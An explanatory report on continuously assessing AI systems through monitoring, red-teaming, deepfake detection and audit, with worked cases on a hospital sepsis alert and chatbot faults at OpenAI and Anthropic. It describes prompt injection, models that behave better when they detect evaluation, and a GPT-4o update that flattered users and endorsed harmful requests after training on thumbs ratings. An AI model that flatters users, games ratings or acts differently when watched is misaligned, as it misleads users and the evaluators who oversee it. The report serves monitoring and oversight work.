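# Continuous AI assessment: monitoring, automated red-teaming, deepfake detection and independent audit

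## Monitoring, red-teaming, detection and audit: the basic terms

Continuous AI assessment means examining an AI system throughout its working life instead of once, before release. It covers the logs and alarms that track a system in use, staged attacks on it, programs that try to spot AI-made media, and inspections by outsiders. Most of the responsibility falls on providers, which build or supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their own work. A hospital that buys software to predict which patients are about to get worse is a deployer. Some organisations are both a provider and a deployer.

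### Why a test before release is not enough

Providers now commonly test their systems before release. These tests are worth having, but much of what they cover changes afterwards as providers update their models and the software around them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for inspecting the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

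A system's inputs can also change over time, as can the relation between inputs and correct answers. Both kinds of change are called drift, and both can make the system perform worse. For example, when a hospital opens a cancer ward, its prediction software receives data on a different mix of patients. If doctors also start treating infections earlier, a blood result that used to precede a crisis may no longer do so, but the software will keep issuing alerts for it.

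Some people also want the system to fail. One of their methods is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it acts against its own user. A release test covers the attacks known at the time and any new ones the testers thought of, but attackers keep looking for others after the release.

Some difficulties would remain even if nothing changed. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in the resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, that an AI system can give different answers to the same request, so a system that passes a test once may not pass it again. They also note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation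 awareness, and it raises the suspicion that models behave well in tests partly because they are being tested.

### Four activities, four questions

People use monitoring, red-teaming, detection and audit loosely, sometimes interchangeably. The terms are easiest to tell apart by the question each activity is used to answer.

Monitoring means collecting and analysing data on a system while it is in use, in order to notice faults, misuse or change. Rao and colleagues separate six things to monitor: whether the system still does what its makers intended, whether the service stays up, whether people can understand its output and get good results from it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society at large. Practitioners at the NIST workshops complained that they often did not know what to measure, or what to do after an alarm. A provider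 may also know little about how customers use its model unless they tell it, while a deployer sees the results but can see little of how the model works internally.

Red-teamers try to make a system fail so that someone can fix the failure. The term comes from US military exercises of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises on AI models and found little agreement on what red-teaming involves. Some crowdsourced testers, short of time, kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, which may have left harder attacks untried. In automated red-teaming, software, usually another AI model, writes the attacks and scores the results. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system fail. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but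 finding none is much weaker evidence that the system has no weaknesses, because the result depends on how hard and how widely the team looked.

Detection means judging whether AI made or altered a particular image, recording or video. A detector is a program that gives the item a score, and its user decides how high a score counts as a warning. The item usually comes from a stranger, so the user cannot inspect the system that made it. Most detectors are themselves AI systems, so the points about drift and attack also apply to them.

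An audit checks whether an organisation's claims are true or whether its practice meets a stated standard. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. The choice of criteria determines what an audit can show. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method. The claim had no bearing on the legal actions over where Clearview had got its pictures of faces.

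Red-teaming can supply evidence for an audit but is a poor substitute for one. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit may share less about their weaknesses.

### Who does the assessing

Standards bodies classify audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In ISO's draft, a first-party audit is conducted by the organisation itself or on its behalf. A second-party audit is conducted by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. A third-party audit is conducted by an independent body, such as a certifier or a government agency. Under these definitions, a provider's own safety team conducts first-party audits, a hospital checking its software supplier conducts a second-party audit, and a medicines regulator conducts third-party audits.

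AI researchers have departed from the standard meanings of these terms. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" for evaluators under contract to the provider, such as a security firm hired to attack its model. *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), classes an audit by an outside consultant acting for the company as first-party. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call the same consultant a third party. Readers therefore learn very little from the label unless they also know who chose the assessor, who paid, and who decided what to publish.

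The term "third-party assessment" is clearest when it means only an examination by a body that neither builds nor uses the system. Whether that body is independent is a separate question. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independence. It requires evaluators to be free to judge and to communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenyan government researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and appear as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran the models. Kenya's contribution therefore does not establish that it could have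 repeated the evaluation alone.

The main argument for using outside assessors is that a company that wants to release a product on time is badly placed to rule that the product is unsafe. But Brundage and colleagues stress that outsiders, whose findings would carry more weight, often cannot see the training process and internal records that the company's staff can. Outside assessors can also fail to test for the right things. NIST, a public body, tested commercial facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST began measuring these differences after Gender Shades, an audit from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning research group.

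Self-assessment is still the norm in law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 relevant provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either and are counted in both groups.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Debates over which systems need outside scrutiny often depend on what "high-risk" means, and people use the term in two senses. Some mean that a system is used for something sensitive. Software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans is high-risk in this sense, even if the program is simple, because its mistakes can deprive someone of a job or a diagnosis. The EU's AI Act lists such uses.

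Others mean a very capable general-purpose model, usually called a "frontier" model, whatever its use. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. They worry that such a model could help a criminal mount a cyberattack, that thieves could steal it, and that a flaw in it would carry over into the many products other companies build on it.

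A twenty-year-old scoring formula can do serious harm in hiring even though it is nowhere near the frontier, while a frontier model remains one even if it is only used to draft birthday messages. To check the hiring formula, an assessor needs data on applicants and outcomes, whereas checking the frontier model requires access to the model and to the company's safety and security practices. Both inspections are appropriate when a hospital uses a frontier model for diagnosis, and Brundage and colleagues say that auditing the developer does not replace checks where the model is used.

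### How far to trust a flag

Monitoring alarms and deepfake detectors both sort cases into flagged and unflagged, and both get some of them wrong. Two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. (Medical papers usually give specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.)

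A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but also lowers sensitivity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 2,162 men who had a blood test for prostate cancer and then a biopsy. At one threshold, the test detected 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer (98% sensitivity) but also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it (an 84% false positive rate). A stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 43% and sensitivity to 72%.

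Sensitivity and the false positive rate rise and fall together as the cut-off changes, so researchers often summarise a test with one number that does not depend on the cut-off. This number, the AUC, is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained to radiologists that the AUC is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Users of the test must still choose a cut-off, even when the AUC is high.

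None of these figures tells the person looking at a flag how likely it is to be right. That depends also on the base rate, meaning how common the thing is among everything the test checks:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator covers the real cases that the test flags, and the denominator covers everything it flags, rightly or wrongly. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, apply the formula to a liver scan with a sensitivity of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 37%. With these same error rates, 88% of the scan's positive results are correct when three-quarters of the patients have an abnormal liver, but only 45% are correct when a quarter do.

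With rare events the effect is drastic. Suppose a deepfake detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and checks 100,000 recordings:

| Fakes among the 100,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

A laboratory test set is often half fake, as in the top row. A company's incoming calls are presumably closer to the bottom row, where staff would investigate about 55 false alarms for each real fake. Better sensitivity would hardly help, but cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would make nearly half of the flags correct.

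### How far to trust a clean record

The opposite puzzle arises when a test finds nothing. If a system passes all of its n tests, how high could its failure rate p still be? The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the tests are independent. The highest failure rate compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

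For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The approximation is good for n above 30 and tolerable below that. At n = 20, it gives 15%, while the exact value is 14%.

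Even a low failure rate can mean many failures when an AI system is heavily used. By this rule, a thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%. A service that answers a million requests a day could pass all those tests and still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even that bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to a thousand independent ones. Drift makes old tests less like current use, and evaluation awareness can make a model behave differently in tests than in real use. The rule also does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose requests at random. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests may occur nearly every time for someone who has found the words that trigger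 it.

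## A hospital sepsis alert: monitoring a prediction system in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have looked for software to warn staff before a patient is visibly in danger. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes it used the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and sent an alert if the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

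### The Michigan test

Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the model did much worse than its developer had reported. They took 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own figures ran from 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert threshold at 6, the stays divided as follows:

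| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert caught 33% of the sepsis cases and went off for 18% of patients. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, less than twice the 7% rate among all patients. Doctors had already recognised many of these cases. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

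Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. Later results fit that explanation in part. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. According to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital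 factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

The model's design was also flawed because it used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Dutta and colleagues cite a test by Kamran and colleagues that counted only the scores from before treatment began. The AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

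### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed the new version in four health systems while the original ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

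Two other groups tested the new version in silent mode, where it produced scores that staff did not see. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston and reported the results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. All three studies defined sepsis using versions of Sepsis-3, which combines a suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

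| Study | Stays or visits | AUC | Correct alerts, at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The model now ranks patients much better, but most of its alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is rare among the people it checks.

The measured accuracy also depends on how researchers define sepsis and score the model. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the model. The usual method, which takes the peak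 score from each hospital stay, gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to how nurses experience the model, one alert at a time. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare nurses, but a mute that starts with a false alert can block a later correct one. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53.

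It is much less clear whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting a benefit from Epic's model. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. But the study compared patients before and after the change, so the odds may have fallen only because the hospital began to record milder cases.

### From scores to outcomes

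A hospital cannot assume these results will apply to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

To monitor the system locally, the hospital should first log each score with its time, input values, model version and alert threshold, and record whether staff saw an alert and what they did about it. Without the version and threshold, the hospital can't tell whether a later change in alerts came from a software update or from a change in the patients.

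Next the hospital has to wait for labels, the records of which patients developed sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, staff must have taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and organ failure can appear up to a day after the suspected infection. The Michigan study's labels relied partly on diagnosis codes, which usually aren't available until the patient goes home. In the four health systems, the median stay for a patient with sepsis was between 6 and 11 days. An analyst who calculates accuracy on Friday for that week's patients will count some alerts as false only because the sepsis has not yet been recorded.

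Once patients' outcomes have been labelled, the hospital can calculate the share of alerts that were right, how many hours of warning they gave, and the system's sensitivity. It should also check calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should develop sepsis. Dutta and colleagues note that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital would first measure how often sepsis follows each band of scores and then check whether those rates hold. Calibration can worsen while the AUC stays the same. For example, if every patient's actual risk halved, the scores would still rank patients in the same order but would overstate their risk.

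Averages can hide large differences between groups. At Tufts, with one threshold for everyone, the alert caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. Among patients without sepsis, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the younger group and 32% of the older group. The 35% figure is rough because the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, but the gap in false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance.

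The hospital should repeat all of this regularly, because of drift. The kinds of drift differ in how soon anyone can notice them:

- Input drift is a change in the data that reach the model, such as an older mix of patients or a laboratory machine that reports in different units. It shows up in the log at once, without labels.
- Base-rate drift is a change in how common sepsis is, which alters the share of alerts that are right.
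- Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to sepsis. Only outcomes can reveal it, so the hospital learns of it late.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC week by week for nearly six months and found no drift.

### When treatment changes the label

Treatment is a more serious problem than delay, because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a warning by giving fluids and steroids, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the successful warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

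Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and misses 20 others who go into shock. Its true sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%, and 30% of its alerts are right. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent half of the 30 cases, the records contain 15 correct alerts and 20 misses. Measured sensitivity falls to 43% and the share of correct alerts to 15%, although the model is as good as before. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off an alert that was preventing 15 cases of shock.

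Sepsis alerts can also bias the results in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, they can help make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched to the new version, which makes a large effect less likely, but the old version was already in use and could have had the same effect.

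The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and compare, but doctors who rely on the alerts may find that hard to defend. Silent mode avoids the problem, but only for a model that staff do not yet use. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes using data on how well the treatment works to estimate what would have happened without the alert. In simulations, this method recovered the model's true accuracy. But it covers only models that make one prediction per patient or stay, so it does not yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

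### A control chart for the alert rate

Because labels are late and distorted, hospitals also need a signal that does not depend on them. The simplest is the share of patients who set off an alert. A control chart plots that share each week and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. Take a hospital with 500 patients a week and a usual alert rate of 18%, as in the Michigan study. The standard error is the typical size of the random variation in the weekly rate, and the customary limits lie three standard errors either side of the usual rate:

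limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.18 ± 3 × √(0.18 × 0.82/500) ≈ 0.18 ± 0.052

The limits are therefore about 12.8% and 23.2%. In a normal week about 90 patients set off an alert, and the hospital should investigate if the number reaches 116 or falls to 64. If nothing has changed, the rate will still cross a limit by chance in roughly one week in 370. Limits this wide keep false alarms rare, but they also make the chart slow to show small shifts. If the true rate rose to 21%, the weekly rate would cross the upper limit only about one week in eight. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from week to week, would usually detect such a shift sooner.

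The formula assumes that patients are independent of one another, but they are not during a flu outbreak, and the same long-stay patients may be counted in several weeks' figures. A hospital should therefore check the limits against its own past data before relying on them.

When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts rose enough to notice without a chart. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

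The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so their results do not show that the pandemic made it less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a sound model should flag more of them. A breach means that the alert rate has changed by more than chance would explain, but the cause could be sicker patients, a faulty data feed, a software update or a worse model.

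The weekly alert count can also stay within its limits while the alerts become less accurate. At the Michigan rates, about 11 of the 90 weekly alerts would be right, and that number could drop to 3 while the total stayed at 90. After a breach, and from time to time without one, someone has to read the records of a sample of patients. The sample must include patients who set off no alert, because the missed cases are among them.

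### What US regulators and accreditors ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has so far mostly recommended this kind of monitoring rather than required it. In draft guidance from January 2025, it told manufacturers that they "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalizing it a top priority for the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). In the meantime, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which states that it is not guidance, asked hospitals and companies which measures they track, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. Manufacturers' groups replied that the FDA should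 rely on the complaint handling and quality controls already required of device makers, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Complaints are a weak way to find missed sepsis, because a nurse who never saw an alert may not know there is anything to report.

These rules do not cover all hospital software. Under US law, decision-support software that meets certain criteria is not a medical device, and the FDA updated its interpretation of those criteria in January 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains. The FDA may therefore not be monitoring a hospital's alerts.

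The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after installing them and report safety problems confidentially. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, gives more specific advice in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), telling buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Michigan needed a decision of this kind in April 2020.

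### Can a small hospital afford it?

Tracking all this requires analysts, and many small hospitals have none available. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that this work is rarely funded.

Even if it had the money, a small hospital would have too few sepsis cases to measure the alert's sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases between them in nearly six months. With 50 cases and a measured sensitivity of 60%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. At 50 patients a week, the control chart's limits around an 18% alert rate would also widen to about 2% and 34%, so almost no change in the rate would cross them.

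Pooling data is the obvious solution, and work on it has started. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its national network for reporting problems to cover AI errors in patient care (ECRI, 2026). In December, it announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so small hospitals will have to wait for any results.

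Vendors could also do more of the monitoring. Epic supplies both the model and the record system that holds the model's inputs and many of the outcomes, so it could send each customer a regular accuracy report at little extra cost. The first version shows the risk of letting a vendor evaluate its own model, although Epic's AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version were close to what outsiders found. A vendor's report would be much more useful if outsiders set the definition of sepsis and could check the calculations.

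A hospital needs its own data to check whether its alert threshold is right and whether its laboratory feed has recently broken, because pooled data and a vendor's national average cannot show either. A small hospital can do this by counting alerts each month and having a nurse or doctor review a few dozen records each quarter. It can also name someone with the authority to turn the alert off.

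## ChatGPT and Claude in 2025: faults that release tests missed

A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, so it can check whether its alerts were right. A chatbot answers questions on almost anything, and for most of its answers, nobody records whether they were good. Its provider relies on test questions before an update and on users' reactions afterwards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post-mortem describing faults its tests had missed and their causes.

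### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and rash decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

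OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

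Before release, the model did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts instead of live users. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, but the company had no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

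The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to do well. Rao and colleagues record that participants in the NIST workshops on monitoring raised this general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

OpenAI relied on the numbers despite the experts' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. After monitoring early use for two days, it changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

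OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The new blocking rule probably matters more than the new tests, because the next fault may be one nobody thought to test for.

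One such fault was ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include the word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. Staff found the cause months later, when they compared users' personality settings. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate elsewhere. A reward signal for that personality had favoured creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to ordinary answers. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and picked up the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its programming agent.

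### Three server faults at Anthropic

The faults that appeared in Claude in August 2025 came from the systems that run the models, not from training. Anthropic says it does not change a released model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, without changing the version number. Complaints that a model has got worse often prove unfounded, as Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirms these faults and traces them to three bugs.

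The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected far more than average. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

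The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious error in a piece of code.

The third fault was in how the servers chose each next word. A model calculates a probability for every candidate word and draws from the most likely ones. A large model runs across many chips, which must coordinate to identify those candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that the servers sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

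Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first, but these checks did not reveal the decline. It blames noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows how much noise can hide. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 1,000 test questions right, and a fault touches 0.8% of requests and spoils half of the answers that would have been right:

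fall in score = 0.8% × 80% × 50% ≈ 0.3 percentage points

random variation (one standard error) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The tester would need about 140,000 questions for a fall that small to reach three standard errors. At the peak of 16%, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which is easy to detect only if the test questions pass through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

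Users noticed the decline, but at first their reports looked like ordinary complaints. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and many customers saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's traffic change because it had seemed routine. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

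### When only the product changes

In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse, although the models and the servers running them were working normally. Customers who used the same models through the API, which lets other software use a model directly, were not affected. Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the decline to changes in the program around the model.

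In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waits. Users found the product less intelligent, but most left the setting alone, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. Another change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, leaving Claude without a record of why it was doing things. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop.

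The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by employees. An unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the exact version customers get.

Similar faults have appeared since. In September 2026, OpenAI's product lead for Codex listed the causes of complaints about the GPT-6 Astra model, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Misconfigured servers had measurably degraded some traffic, and an optional experiment in managing the model's working context had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.

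### A monitoring loop for chatbots and agents

A provider can guard against such faults with checks before and after each change. The first is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the team reruns whenever anything changes, including prompts, default settings and server software. Easy questions are useful in this suite because their scores vary little. If a model gets 99.9% of them right, random variation on 1,000 questions is only about 0.1 points, and the 0.8% fault in the earlier example would lower the score by 0.4 points, provided it spoils easy answers as often as hard ones. Harder questions are still necessary to detect subtler losses of ability. The team should also add a permanent test for each fault it finds, as Anthropic did when it added a check for unexpected characters. Because of drift, the team needs to add new questions from current use while keeping the old ones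 for comparison.

The next step is a staged rollout, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Comparing the new and old versions over the same days keeps a news event or a school holiday from distorting the result. Each stage has to last long enough for slow faults to emerge. A ten-minute trial would not have triggered the Claude Code memory bug, which occurred only after an hour's break.

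During and after the rollout, the team reviews a random sample of logs. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 375 of them, though a reviewer still has to recognise it. To cover more, a classifier, usually another model, can score thousands of conversations while people check some of its decisions. Their checks supply the classifier's error rates, which the team can use to correct its count:

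true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier for flattery has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. If it flags 6% of answers before an update and 9% after, the true rate has risen from about 2.6% to 6.6%. Flattery has become two and a half times as common, although the share of flagged answers has grown by only half. People need to check a new sample after each update, because the classifier may make different errors on the new model's answers.

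User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. They are much easier to interpret if the team can sort them by platform, version and setting and compare them with a dated list of every change. Anthropic could not readily do this in August 2025.

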